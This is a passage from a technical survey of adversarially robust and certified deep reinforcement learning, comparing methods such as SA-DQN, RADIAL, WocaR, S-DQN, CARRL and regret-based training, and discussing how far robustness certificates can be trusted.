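R(s) = max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner maximum is positive if some reading in the perturbation set B(s) would change the action. Once a* leads by at least the small margin c at every reading, the penalty stays at −c and stops affecting training. In the two-unit network, the greedy action at x = 0.5 is to go. At radius 0.1, waiting is at least 0.2 worse than going at every reading, so with c = 0.1 the penalty is already at its minimum of −0.1. Radius 0.4 includes the reading x = 0.1, where waiting is 0.4 better, and the penalty pushes the value of going up relative to waiting there.

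Training can either search for the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that stays within the radius, or bound it from above with a convex relaxation. The search may miss the worst reading. In all four Atari games, PGD-trained agents had no certified actions, while agents trained with the relaxation had the certified shares of 47.5% to 100% described earlier.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues modify PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy outputs a mean action μ(s) and draws its action around that mean with covariance Σ. The penalty is

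½ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The penalty for a stochastic policy measures how far a false reading can move the mean action relative to the policy's own randomness. For DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, the penalty is the distance between the actions chosen from the true state and from the false reading. Both penalties follow from the bound on how much value the policy can lose when its action probabilities change. An ordinary gradient search for the worst false reading can't start at the true state, because the difference between the actions and its gradient are both zero there. One method therefore adds random noise to the search steps (SGLD), and the other uses a convex relaxation.

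The table gives average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Task and radius | Ordinary PPO | Penalty with noisy search | Penalty with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

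None of these policies has a certified return. The relaxation gives provable limits on the change in action, but the noisy search did better under attack in all three tasks. The relaxation did better on an inverted pendulum trained with DDPG, where at radius 0.3 it kept the full return of 1,000 under attack and the noisy search kept 423. Simply training PPO on attacked observations worked far worse. With attacks on half of the training steps, the Hopper policy earned 174 even without an attack.

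### Penalising overlapping bounds

Oikarinen and colleagues' method, RADIAL, combines the ordinary loss with a loss computed from bounds:

L = κL_ordinary + (1 − κ)L_adv, with κ between 0 and 1

For a DQN, let a be the action taken in state s and Q_diff(s, y) the amount by which its Q-value exceeds that of another action y, or zero if it doesn't. Then

L_adv = Σ over y of Q_diff(s, y) · max(0, Q_u(s, y) − Q_l(s, a) + ½Q_diff(s, y))

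The first factor keeps the loss small when the two actions are almost equally good. The second measures how far the upper bound for y exceeds the lower bound for a, plus a safety margin. At x = 0.5 and radius 0.4, interval bounds give waiting a value of at most 1.4 and going a value of at least 0.2. Going is 0.4 better than waiting at the reading, and the margin is 0.2, so the loss is 0.4 × (1.4 − 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.56. Much of this loss comes from the loose interval for waiting, and training can remove that part without changing any decision.

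RADIAL uses interval propagation because it is fast. Training took 17 hours in total on the researchers' hardware, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. On RoadRunner, RADIAL scored slightly lower than SA-DQN without an attack (44,495 versus 45,870) but much higher under PGD at 5/255 (23,820 versus 3,350). The share of certified actions at 1/255 rose from 60.2% to 99.4%.

On Pong, however, SA-DQN had certificates for all its actions at 1/255 and RADIAL for only 89.4%, but at 5/255 RADIAL won 21–0 while SA-DQN lost almost every point. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the greedy worst-case reward, which is the return when the agent always takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds allow. Computing it takes one episode instead of a search over all action sequences, but the greedy choice need not lead to the lowest total, so the result is an estimate and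 does not certify the return. In a short Freeway test, it matched the exhaustive search at three radii and overestimated the worst-case return in 3 of 40 episodes at two others.

The PPO version needs a different formula because continuous actions can't be compared pair by pair. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than average and less likely if worse. RADIAL uses the lower bound on the probability of a good action and the upper bound on that of a bad one. As *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) writes it, the resulting loss satisfies L_PPO(ŝ) ≤ L_RADIAL(s) for every ŝ in B(s). This bounds the training loss at the sampled states, not the return. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual name "certified defence" for such training because it provides no certificate for data the network hasn't seen.

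### Learning the value under attack

SA-DQN treats each step separately, and RADIAL's weights reflect the future reward the policy would get if there were no further attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposes WocaR, which instead estimates a policy's value when its later observations are also false.

Let A_adv(s′) contain every action that the policy would take after some reading in B(s′). The Bellman update is

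Q_wc(s, a) ← E[R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions instead. For the robot that must choose between a detour and a narrow passage, an attacker can make it pass the pedestrian on either side, so both actions are in A_adv and the minimum is −0.25. Ignoring discounting, the update passes this value back to the fork. The shortcut then falls from about 1 to −0.25, and the detour, worth 0.8, becomes the better choice.

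Liang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's exact worst-case value. If a convex relaxation supplies a larger set than A_adv, the result is a sound lower bound. Both proofs apply the update exactly, in every state and for every action. The actual method trains a second network, the worst-attack critic, to reduce the average of

(r + γ · min over a′ of Q_wc(s′, a′) − Q_wc(s, a))²

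over sampled transitions. This loss doesn't prevent the critic from overestimating the value in some states, particularly those that an attack would reach but ordinary training episodes rarely visit. With continuous actions, a 50-step gradient search looks for the minimum and may stop above it. The learned value is therefore an estimate, even though the bounds used to find the possible actions are sound. In the experiments it rose and fell with the reward under attack but on a different scale, because training rescales the rewards.

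The full loss is L_RL + κ₁L_wst + κ₂L_reg. L_wst is the negative of the policy's average Q_wc, so reducing it favours actions that remain good under attack. In the PPO form given in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q_wc replaces PPO's usual measure of how much better an action is than average. L_reg penalises changes in the policy's output and multiplies the penalty by w(s), the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state. In Pong, w(s) is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

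Liang and colleagues compared the DQN versions on BankHeist, an Atari game, using attacks with a radius of 3/255. The strongest attack on the robust agents was PA-AD, in which a trained attacker chooses how to change the policy's output and a gradient step finds an observation that produces that change. The certified shares come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who used a radius of 1/255 and different copies of the agents.

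| Training | Clean reward | Lowest reward under attack | Certified actions at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 489 | 98% |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 508 | 98% |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 754 | None reported |

### Training smoothed agents

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that adding noise to a finished policy could ruin its ordinary performance. Their remedy for DQNs, S-DQN, leaves the finished Q-network unchanged and trains a second network D, the denoiser, to clean the observation first. One part of its loss is the squared difference between D(s + noise) and the clean state s. The other is the usual DQN error,

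r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(D(s + noise), a)

so the denoiser also learns to preserve details that affect the Q-values. The table shows rewards without an attack and under the more damaging of two attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13/255. The noise level is 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 48,320 → 0 |
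| with noise | −20.8 → −21 | 22.2 → 0 | 29,640 → 0 |
| with noise and denoiser | 20.4 → 18.4 | 34 → 6.6 | 47,480 → 0 |
| RADIAL | 21 → −21 | 32.6 → 21 | 39,620 → 620 |
| with noise | −21 → −21 | 22.2 → 21.8 | 13,420 → 3,180 |
| with noise and denoiser | 21 → 14 | 33 → 32 | 39,380 → 11,220 |

Noise alone made RADIAL lose every point on Pong, and the denoiser restored its full score. The Freeway result conflicts with that of Wu and colleagues, whose RADIAL agent kept its score at much higher noise levels, so the damage from noise depends on the particular network. Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothing as adding noise only at test time, but Kumar and colleagues had trained their agents with noise. The comparison therefore measures how much adding noise harms a finished policy, not how well policy smoothing performs as first published.

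S-DQN chooses its action by a vote. Each noisy copy of the observation counts as one vote for its greedy action. The vote shares replace the rescaled Q-values in CROP's formula for the certified radius, so the range of the Q-values is no longer needed. With the RADIAL network, the average radius was 0.104 on Pong, 0.113 on Freeway and 0.058 on RoadRunner. With 100 samples at 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.16 times the noise level, so the Freeway and RoadRunner averages are close to the maximum.

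These radii are ℓ₂ limits, so a radius of 0.113 spread evenly over an image of 84 by 84 pixels allows a change of only a third of 1/255 per pixel, far below the changes in the attack tests. The return bounds cover even smaller changes. On Pong the certified score is 18 for ℓ₂ errors of up to 0.005 per step, which would let an attacker limited to 256 grey levels change only one pixel by one level. On RoadRunner the same limit over 2,500 steps adds up to five times the noise level. But 10,000 episodes can support a bound on the median return only up to 3.4 times the noise level, so the reported bound of 14,001 needs far more evidence than a normal test provides.

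For PPO, Sun and colleagues add the noise during training. Their S-PPO computes an action for each of many noisy copies of an observation and uses the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. If an error in the observation is half as large as the noise level, the new median provably lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the actions computed without the error.

On Walker2d, the median policy from 15 training runs with Zhang and colleagues' penalty had a return of 4,329 without an attack and 718 under the strongest attack at radius 0.075. Adding noise after training left these returns almost unchanged, at 4,290 and 717. Training with both the penalty and the noise raised them to 4,566 and 4,026. The certified return was 4,420, but only for ℓ₂ errors of up to 0.01 per step, while the attack could cause an ℓ₂ error of 0.31. On Hopper, the combined method had a return of 2,894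 without an attack and 1,523 under attack, compared with 2,772 and 1,087 for the penalty alone.

### How stronger attacks lowered the figures

Smoothed agents looked more robust than they were because the usual PGD attack ignores the noise the agent adds. Against S-DQN with an ordinary Q-network, this attack lowered the Freeway score only from 34 to 32. An attack that accounted for the noise lowered it to 6.6.

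Sun and colleagues also used trained attackers to retest earlier PPO methods at radius 0.075. Each cell gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under attack.

| Method and task | Original paper | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty, Hopper | 3,523 → 1,403 | 2,772 → 1,087 |
| RADIAL, Hopper | 3,738 → 3,252 | 3,291 → 900 |
| RADIAL, Walker2d | 5,252 → 4,475 | 2,221 → 132 |

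The retest used newly trained agents and reported medians over 15 runs, which explains part of the difference, especially for RADIAL on Walker2d. On Hopper, most of the difference comes from the change in attack, since the retrained RADIAL agents still earned 3,056 under the type of attack used in the original paper. WocaR did better on Walker2d, where its lowest return was 1,950, but fell to 1,111 on Hopper.

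Newer evaluations routinely include trained attackers. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares its method with all three of these on continuous control, using six attacks, two of which train an attacker. On the smaller tasks, it trains RADIAL for 4 million steps and the other methods for 2 million. For Atari, it rebuilds WocaR because the original code prepares the games differently, so WocaR's published scores aren't directly comparable with those of SA-DQN and RADIAL.

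*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters for ordinary PPO. On one task, the return fell from 3,081 to 756 under the strongest attack that doesn't train an attacker, and to 79 under a trained one. On another, it fell from 5,048 to 918 and −213, respectively. The rewards under attack reported in 2020 may therefore be far above the true worst case. A certified share of actions doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

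Neither kind of result covers changes outside the set. According to *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), SA-DQN and RADIAL agents were less robust than ordinary ones to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

### When smooth behaviour costs reward

Suppose two states are at most 2ε apart and need different actions. Some reading then lies within ε of both. A policy with an action certificate in each state would take the same action after that reading as in either state, so it would take the same action in both and be wrong in at least one. If the state varies continuously, no state within ε of a point where the action changes can have a certificate.

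Robust training lowers the clean score more when states that need different actions are close together relative to the radius. A one-pixel movement of the ball in Pong changes the image by far more than 1/255, so that radius shouldn't prevent the agent from reacting to it. In the original tests, RADIAL's clean scores on Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner were at least as high as the ordinary DQN's. On Freeway, RADIAL lost less than one point out of 34, while SA-DQN lost four.

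Robot positions and speeds vary continuously, and the radii are much larger. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO earned 5,566 without an attack, compared with 4,724 for RADIAL and 4,175 for Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Both robust policies had trained at radius 0.15. At half that radius, the ordinary policy still led under the attack used, with 5,179 against 4,480 and 4,179. It fell behind only at the full radius, where its score dropped to 1,484. In this test, ordinary PPO was therefore the better choice for a designer who expects only the smaller errors.

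WocaR's weight w(s) can make this conflict worse. In the narrow passage, one side is safe and the other leads to a collision, which makes both w(s) and the penalty for changing sides large. If the pedestrian's two possible positions are within 2ε of each other, that penalty discourages the only behaviour that works when readings are accurate. The worst-attack value partly compensates by steering the policy away from the passage.

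Smoothness can also improve clean performance. Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the clean return on Humanoid, which has 376 inputs and is hard to learn. On Jumper, a game with many generated levels, RADIAL lowered the clean score from 8.69 to 6.59 on training levels but only from 4.22 to 3.85 on new ones. On CoinRun, the score fell from 8.31 to 7.12 on training levels and didn't fall on new ones. Part of the drop on training levels was therefore performance that didn't carry over to new levels anyway. These experiments don't show how much of the remaining drop comes from states that need different actions and how much from a training loss that is harder to optimise.

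### Retraining or protecting a finished policy

Retraining is the better choice for certifying a large image network with bounds, because with an ordinary DQN, CARRL would have to choose between equally uninformative lower bounds. The Walker2d results also favour retraining the policy for smoothing, but S-DQN shows that training a denoiser can be enough when the Q-network cannot be changed.

A small controller may not need retraining. CARRL restored the full cartpole reward under attack with the original network, and its bounds took less than a millisecond to compute. CARRL also lets the designer change the radius after deployment, or use a different one for each reading. RADIAL, by contrast, builds its protection into the weights. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its Pong agent still scored 20 when the attack changed pixels by up to 0.02 of their range, but scored −20.2 when the limit rose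 to 0.03.

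## Finding and reducing excess caution

Shrinking the radius is the easiest way to make an agent less cautious, but it also removes protection, so it is a poor choice if the caution has some other cause. CARRL's reward fell at large radii in all three test tasks, and at least five causes could produce such a fall.

| Cause of excess caution | How to detect it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds on the network's output | Compare the computed lower bound with the lowest value among densely sampled states | Tighter bounds, or splitting the set |
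| Worst cases of different actions taken at different states | Compute the loss at each sampled state and compare the largest with the certificate | Bounding the difference between two actions |
| States that physics or earlier readings rule out | Count the sampled states that could not have followed from the previous step | Tracking the possible states over time |
| An error assumed to be maximal at every step | Replay recorded sensor errors and compare the return with the return under attack | Limits on how fast the error changes, or a different criterion |
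| Cautious actions that lead to states absent from training | Give the agent accurate readings and compare the states it visits with the training data | Using the cautious rule during training too |

### Measuring the excess in one decision

The two-action network shows how to separate the effect of loose bounds from the effect of taking worst cases at different states. At radius 1, with x between −0.5 and 1.5, the robot waits and can lose at most 1.4. The certified loss depends on how the program computes it:

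| | Fast-Lin bounds | Exact bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each action bounded separately | 2.525 | 1.9 |
| Difference between the actions bounded at the same state | 2.15 | 1.4 |

Of the 2.525, loose bounds account for 0.625, and taking the two worst cases at different states accounts for another 0.5, as calculated earlier. Bounding the difference, 1.4 − 2h₂, avoids combining worst cases from different states, but the result is still 2.15 because Fast-Lin's lower line allows h₂ to be as low as −0.375. Reaching 1.4 requires both bounding the difference and using tighter bounds.

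Sampling can reveal both errors without an exact solver. At the five states −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the largest loss at any one state is 1.4, and the highest value of going minus the lowest value of waiting is 1.9. With more inputs, samples may miss the extremes, so these figures help with diagnosis but can't replace the certificate.

These improvements don't change what the robot does, because it would wait even with the exact minima. A weak certificate and an overcautious action are therefore separate problems, and a designer who cares about behaviour should count how often better bounds would change the action.

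### Where tighter bounds help

In a collision avoidance task, Everett and colleagues ran one agent with the fast bounds and another with the full linear program. Over 60 episodes, the two methods chose the same action on more than 99% of steps for radii below 0.1, and their rewards were nearly the same. The methods disagreed more often at larger radii. The fast bounds did slightly better when the radius was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large, because their looseness acts like a slightly larger radius.

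The agreement is limited evidence because the linear program is also a relaxation, so both methods could share an error that an exact solver would avoid. The researchers also compared the bounds with the network itself, which they could sample exhaustively because only the pedestrian's two coordinates were uncertain. The bounds were tight for a small set and moderately loose for a medium one. For a large set, the lowest sampled value of the rightmost heading was 0.3, while its lower bound was 0.16. The gap is 11% of the range of possible rewards but changes the agent's choice only if another heading's bound falls inside it.

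CARRL's average reward peaked at a radius of about 0.1, where tighter bounds would have changed very few decisions. Tighter bounds matter more at large radii, for deeper networks with many undecided units, and when someone needs the certified number itself.

Everett and colleagues suggest that loose bounds may also explain why the robot at radius 2.0 fled from a perfectly observed pedestrian and never reached its goal. They add that cautious actions may take the robot to places unlike its training data, where its Q-values are unreliable. The robot could also behave this way with tight bounds and reliable Q-values. The Q-value of turning away is the expected return if the robot heads for its goal from the next step on, so discounting lowers it only slightly for one step of retreat. At the next step the robot faces the same comparison and may retreat again, until time runs out.

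Rerunning the robot experiment with densely sampled minima would show whether loose bounds cause the excess caution. They didn't cause it in Pong, where the agent used exact minima, or when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian, a method that uses no bounds and made the robot even more cautious.

Splitting the input set, as branch and bound does, also tightens bounds. It reduces the mismatch between states too, because the true state lies in only one piece and the program can compute the loss within each piece. In the two-action example, pieces of width w give a certified loss of 1.4 + w for w up to 0.5, so eight pieces give 1.65 and twenty give 1.5. As with a grid, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Eight pieces per input makes 4,096 boxes for cartpole's four inputs and far too many to check for an image.

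### Ruling out states with earlier readings

Exact bounds still cover every state in the set, including states that the agent could have excluded. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that the worst-case state can be up to 2ε from the true one, since both need only lie within ε of the reading. Their remedy keeps a set M of possible states and updates it at every step:

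M_next = (states reachable from M by the last action) ∩ (states within ε of the new reading)

Suppose a pedestrian moves along a line at up to one metre per second, and the robot measures the pedestrian's position every tenth of a second with an error of up to half a metre.

| Reading | Positions it allows | Positions reachable from the last step | Positions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | – | −0.5 to 0.5 |
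| 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.6 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.7 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

After three readings the set is 0.4 metres wide instead of one metre, and it still contains the true position. If the set became empty, the agent would know that the assumed radius or speed limit was wrong. But the set doesn't narrow when the error is constant. If the pedestrian stands still at 0.5 and every reading is 0, the set stays one metre wide.

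Computing the intersection exactly is infeasible in large state spaces, so Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to predict a few possible true states from past readings and actions. The agent then takes the action whose lowest value across those states is highest. For Atari games, they use a diffusion model, which removes noise from an image in steps, to generate several cleaned versions of each frame. Neither method is sound, because the predicted states may not include the true one.

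The agent also applies the cautious rule while it learns. Its training target is r + γ max over a′ of min over m in M of Q(m, a′), so its values reflect how it will later choose actions. This addresses the problem of cautious actions leading to states the agent hasn't trained on, but training requires access to the true states and a simulated attacker.

In a continuous gridworld where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, the full method earned 163 without an attack and 176 under a gradient attack of radius 0.5. An ordinary DQN earned 156.5 and −53. The researchers then tested each half of the method alone:

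| Method used at test time | Gridworld, gradient attack of 0.5 | Pong, trained attacker at 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over random states near the reading | −71 | −21 |
| One inferred state and an ordinary DQN | 45.7 | 18.8 |
| Worst case over inferred states | 176 | 19.3 |

On Pong, cleaning the image accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the worst-case rule adds less than the variation between episodes. In the gridworld, the combination is much better than either method alone. However, the first row is somewhat unfair to the worst-case rule because that agent was trained with inferred states but tested without them. All these averages come from ten episodes.

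The diffusion model works because pixel noise produces images that the game could never show. If an attack instead moves the ball to another plausible position, the image still looks like one from the game. Sun and Zheng acknowledge that a stronger attacker might alter both the pixels and the meaning of an image, and they leave open how an attacker could manipulate the agent's beliefs. Cleaning also reduces reward somewhat when there is no attack. On Freeway without an attack, the slower diffusion model scored 28.8 and a faster one scored 31.2, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN.

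They also prove a bound on the value lost to pessimism in a version of the method that uses the full ball. The gap from the best value without an attack is eventually at most Δ(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², where Δ is proportional to the radius and to how fast rewards and transitions change between neighbouring states. For γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies Δ by 19,900. Even if rewards are at most 1 and change by only 0.01 per unit of distance, and transitions don't depend on the state, a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 39 out of a possible 100. The bound shows that the loss shrinks with the radius, but it is too loose to predict the loss in a real task.

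### Limiting how fast the error changes

Another way to exclude unrealistic cases is to limit the sequence of errors. TCRL (2026), mentioned earlier, does this, as do Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They give the example of wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. Besides the usual limit ‖eₜ‖ ≤ ε on each error, they require

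‖eₜ₊₁ − eₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

and usually set ε̄ to ε/5. Reversing a maximal error then takes ten steps.

How much this helps depends on the system. The earlier lane controller steers back by half the measured distance at each step. Suppose another controller overcorrects and steers back by one and a half times that distance. With errors of up to 0.1, the largest long-run distances from the centre are:

| Correction at each step | Errors free to jump | Errors changing by at most 0.02 | Constant errors |
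|---|---|---|---|
| Half the measured distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One and a half times the measured distance | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The overcorrecting controller is most vulnerable to errors that alternate between left and right, which the new limit excludes. The gentler controller is most vulnerable to a constant error, which the limit still allows, so its worst case stays the same.

Liang, Sun and colleagues use the limit to train agents rather than to certify them. Their method, GRAD, builds up a collection of agents and attackers by repeatedly training a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers, then a new attacker against a mixture of the agents. On five simulated robots, GRAD's average return under attacks with limited changes was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. GRAD can need many rounds of training. Its convergence proof covers finite episodes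 with discrete actions, whereas the experiments used continuous actions.

WocaR, the method that learns a worst-attack value, performed worst when the trained attacker could change the observation error by only 0.02 per step, and improved as this limit was relaxed. An attacker without the limit can use every sequence that a limited one can, so its best attack must be at least as harmful, but the unlimited attackers had failed to find it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit makes the search easier by leaving fewer choices. A realistic restriction can therefore make the true worst case less severe and still expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. But the assumption doesn't cover sensor faults that make the reading jump.

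### Regret and weighted beliefs

The remedies so far change the bounds or the set. Others replace the minimum itself. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, average over the possible true states, giving more weight to those from which an attacker would have wanted to produce this reading. In their main version, A3B, each state s near the reading o gets a score

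z(s) = KL(π(o) ‖ π(s)) / KL(π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s))

where KL measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and ν(s) is the reading that a 50-step gradient attack would choose in state s. The score is low if the attacker had a much more disruptive reading available. The weight of a state is proportional to e^z(s).

Training then penalises the difference between the reward the policy would earn if the reading were true and the weighted average of that reward over the possible states. The penalty also covers later steps, and it is much milder than one based on the worst case. If the gradient attack finds the most disruptive reading, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no state can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another. One dangerous state scoring 1 among 99 harmless states scoring 0 gets less than 3% of the weight.

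An earlier method from the same group, RAD, keeps the minimum but applies it to regret. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) define regret as the policy's value without an attacker minus its value with one. Minimising the largest regret directly would mean searching over all attackers, so they add up a simpler quantity over the episode:

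R(o, a) − min over s near o of R(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward. Both terms refer to the same action, unlike in ordinary minimax regret, which compares an action with the best alternative. An action that is equally poor in every state therefore has no regret at all. In the two-action example, treating the Q-values as immediate rewards, going has a regret of 0.2 at radius 0.1 and waiting has none. Regret alone would make the robot wait even though going is better at every possible state.

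Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be too conservative, and one version of RAD ranks actions by value minus β times regret. With β = 1, this score equals the action's minimum value in a one-step task, so the robot switches from going to waiting at radius 0.2, as CARRL does with exact bounds. With β = 0.5, it switches at 0.4. Raising β moves the agent from trusting its reading towards assuming the worst.

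The table gives scores without an attack, then under two attacks.

| Method | Highway driving | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 22.8 → 13.6, 15.2 | 21 → −20, −19 |
| CARRL | 24.4 → 4.9, 12.4 | 13 → 11, 6 |
| WocaR | 21.5 → 6.2, 6.2 | 21 → 18.7, 20 |
| RAD, PPO version | 21.0 → 20.6, 20.0 | 21 → 20.1, 20.8 |
| A3B | 23.8 → 23.2, 22.6 | 21 → 20.8, 21 |

CARRL's results on Pong fit the usual complaint that worst-case methods are too cautious, since it lost eight points even without an attack. On Highway, it matched an ordinary agent when there was no attack, but its performance collapsed under attack, so the problem there was too little protection.

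The comparison between RAD and A3B is also uncertain because the two papers report identical Highway scores for CARRL, RADIAL and WocaR but different radii for the gradient attack, 3/255 in the 2023 paper and 0.1 in the 2024 paper. Neither RAD nor A3B produces a certificate, so their scores are the only evidence of protection.

### Adapting among several policies

A fixed policy has to be equally cautious whether or not anyone is attacking. Protected, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, instead trains a set of policies, none of which does better than another against every attacker. Belaire and colleagues, who compare Protected with A3B, report that the agent then plays 800 episodes against the actual attacker and after each one shifts weight towards the policies that earned more reward. The table shows returns under a trained attacker.

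| Task | Protected without adaptation | Protected with adaptation | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,411 | 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,803 | 4,931 |
| Hopper | 2,210 | 2,896 | 2,580 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,312 | 3,205 |

Adaptation helped in every task and beat A3B in three of the four. It also reduced unnecessary caution, raising the no-attack return on HalfCheetah from 4,777 to 7,095. But the agent has to survive its mistakes while it learns which policy to use. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't wait until after a catastrophe to adapt, and that the method adapts only at the end of an episode when it could respond at every step. Both objections are fair for cars, though they come from the developers of a competing method. Adaptation is easier to justify for a system that runs many short, low-stakes episodes. Even then, an attacker could hold back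 until the agent becomes less cautious, then attack.

### Is the worst case the right criterion?

The argument for guarding against the worst case is that a policy with a good average return can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Li and colleagues (2026) argue that safety-critical applications often need a risk-averse measure. The measure they certify approaches the worst case as β becomes more negative. In the earlier example with an average return of 0.9, it falls to 0.23 at β = −10. Designers can therefore choose settings between the average and the worst case, but the measure still requires probabilities, and nobody knows how likely an attacker is to choose a particular reading.

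If a single successful attack can cause a crash, a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence that a policy is safe. In a highway experiment from the RAD paper, attacks changed RADIAL's action in only 5% of attempts, yet its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. Attacks changed the action of one version of RAD in 60% of attempts, but it still scored 20.1.

The opposing argument is that the worst case usually requires an improbable combination of errors. Suppose the errors in the four cartpole readings are independent and uniform. The chance that all four are within 10% of their limits in the most harmful combination of directions is about 1 in 160,000 at each step, but CARRL assumes the worst combination at every step. An agent that plans for this may be useless in normal conditions, like the robot that never reached its goal. It may also be unsafe, since a vehicle that swerves or brakes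 for hazards that aren't there can endanger people nearby.

The two sides differ over how severe the bad outcome is and whether its probability stays fixed. At radius 0.3 in the two-action example, going is worth 1 on average under uniform noise and 0.4 at worst, while waiting is always worth 0.6. If an attacker forces the worst outcome with probability q and the noise is otherwise uniform, going is better on average when q is below two-thirds. If the worst outcome were a crash worth −10, going would be better only when q is below 3.6%. The worst-case rule selects waiting in both cases, regardless of q.

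That is a clear defect when the errors come from a sensor with known statistics. It is much less of a defect when they come from an attacker who watches the policy, because q then depends on the policy, and an agent that starts taking the risky action gives the attacker a reason to strike more often.

A designer can also apply the worst-case test only to outcomes that must never happen. The agent first rejects every action whose lower bound falls below a chosen threshold, then picks the action with the highest ordinary Q-value among the rest. With the threshold at 0.3, the example robot would keep going for any radius up to 0.35, compared with 0.2 under CARRL. This limits caution to severe losses, but the agent needs a fallback for readings where every action's lower bound falls below the threshold.

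## Judging whether a certificate can be relied on

A certificate can be mathematically correct but irrelevant to the system someone wants to deploy, so a reviewer should establish what the certificate covers before checking the proof. The table lists the questions in a useful order, with answers for the main certificates of Yang and colleagues, whose method, CAROL, follows a policy through a learned model of a simulated robot.

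| Question | Answer for CAROL | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity does the certificate bound? | The expected reward under the worst sensor errors | A single unlucky run, which can earn less |
| Over which states and errors? | Errors of up to 1/255 in every input at every step | Larger errors, including the 0.05 to 0.075 used in training |
| For how many steps? | Short runs, with poor bounds by 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah | The rest of a 1,000-step episode |
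| From which starting conditions? | An average over 25 sampled starts | Any particular start |
| With what confidence? | The allowance for model error covers 90% of predictions | The other 10%, and sampling error in the average |
| For exactly which policy? | A deterministic version of the trained policy | The version that acts partly at random, as in training |

Readers need to know the scale of the certified quantity as well as its name. In a 200-step task that gives a reward of 1 per step, a certified return of 80 is weak if the return is a plain sum, which can reach 200. It is very good if the designer discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99, because the maximum is then about 87.

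The number of steps a certificate covers matters less if rewards can't be negative. A lower bound on the total reward from the first ten steps is then also a lower bound for the whole episode, though probably a loose one. If later rewards can be negative, as in a task that penalises collisions, a ten-step bound doesn't limit how much reward the policy can lose after the tenth step.

A reviewer should ask how the designer chose the starting conditions and how many there were. Suppose the certificate reaches the required level at all of 25 randomly drawn starts. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that it would reach that level at 89% or more of possible starts. To show the same for 99%, the designer would need 299 random starts without a failure.

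A certificate's stated confidence should apply to the whole claim, including every estimate used to make it. CAROL's allowance for model error is a difficult case because it comes from runs without an attack.

### Bracketing the true worst case

A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, and any actual attack gives an upper bound. In a hypothetical example, a policy averages 200 without an attack and 180 under the strongest known attack, and its certified average is 120. Apart from sampling error, the true worst-case average lies between 120 and 180. The policy therefore passes if the application needs an average of at least 100 and fails if it needs 190, regardless of the certificate, but it is not yet known whether the policy passes if the application needs 150.

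The gap of 60 could come from a loose proof, a weak attack, or both. If a tighter bounding method raised the certificate to 170, that would show the attack was already close to the worst case. If a trained attacker lowered the return to 130, that would show the proof was nearly tight. Both are worth trying, since the choice of attack can greatly change the result, as it did for RADIAL on Hopper.

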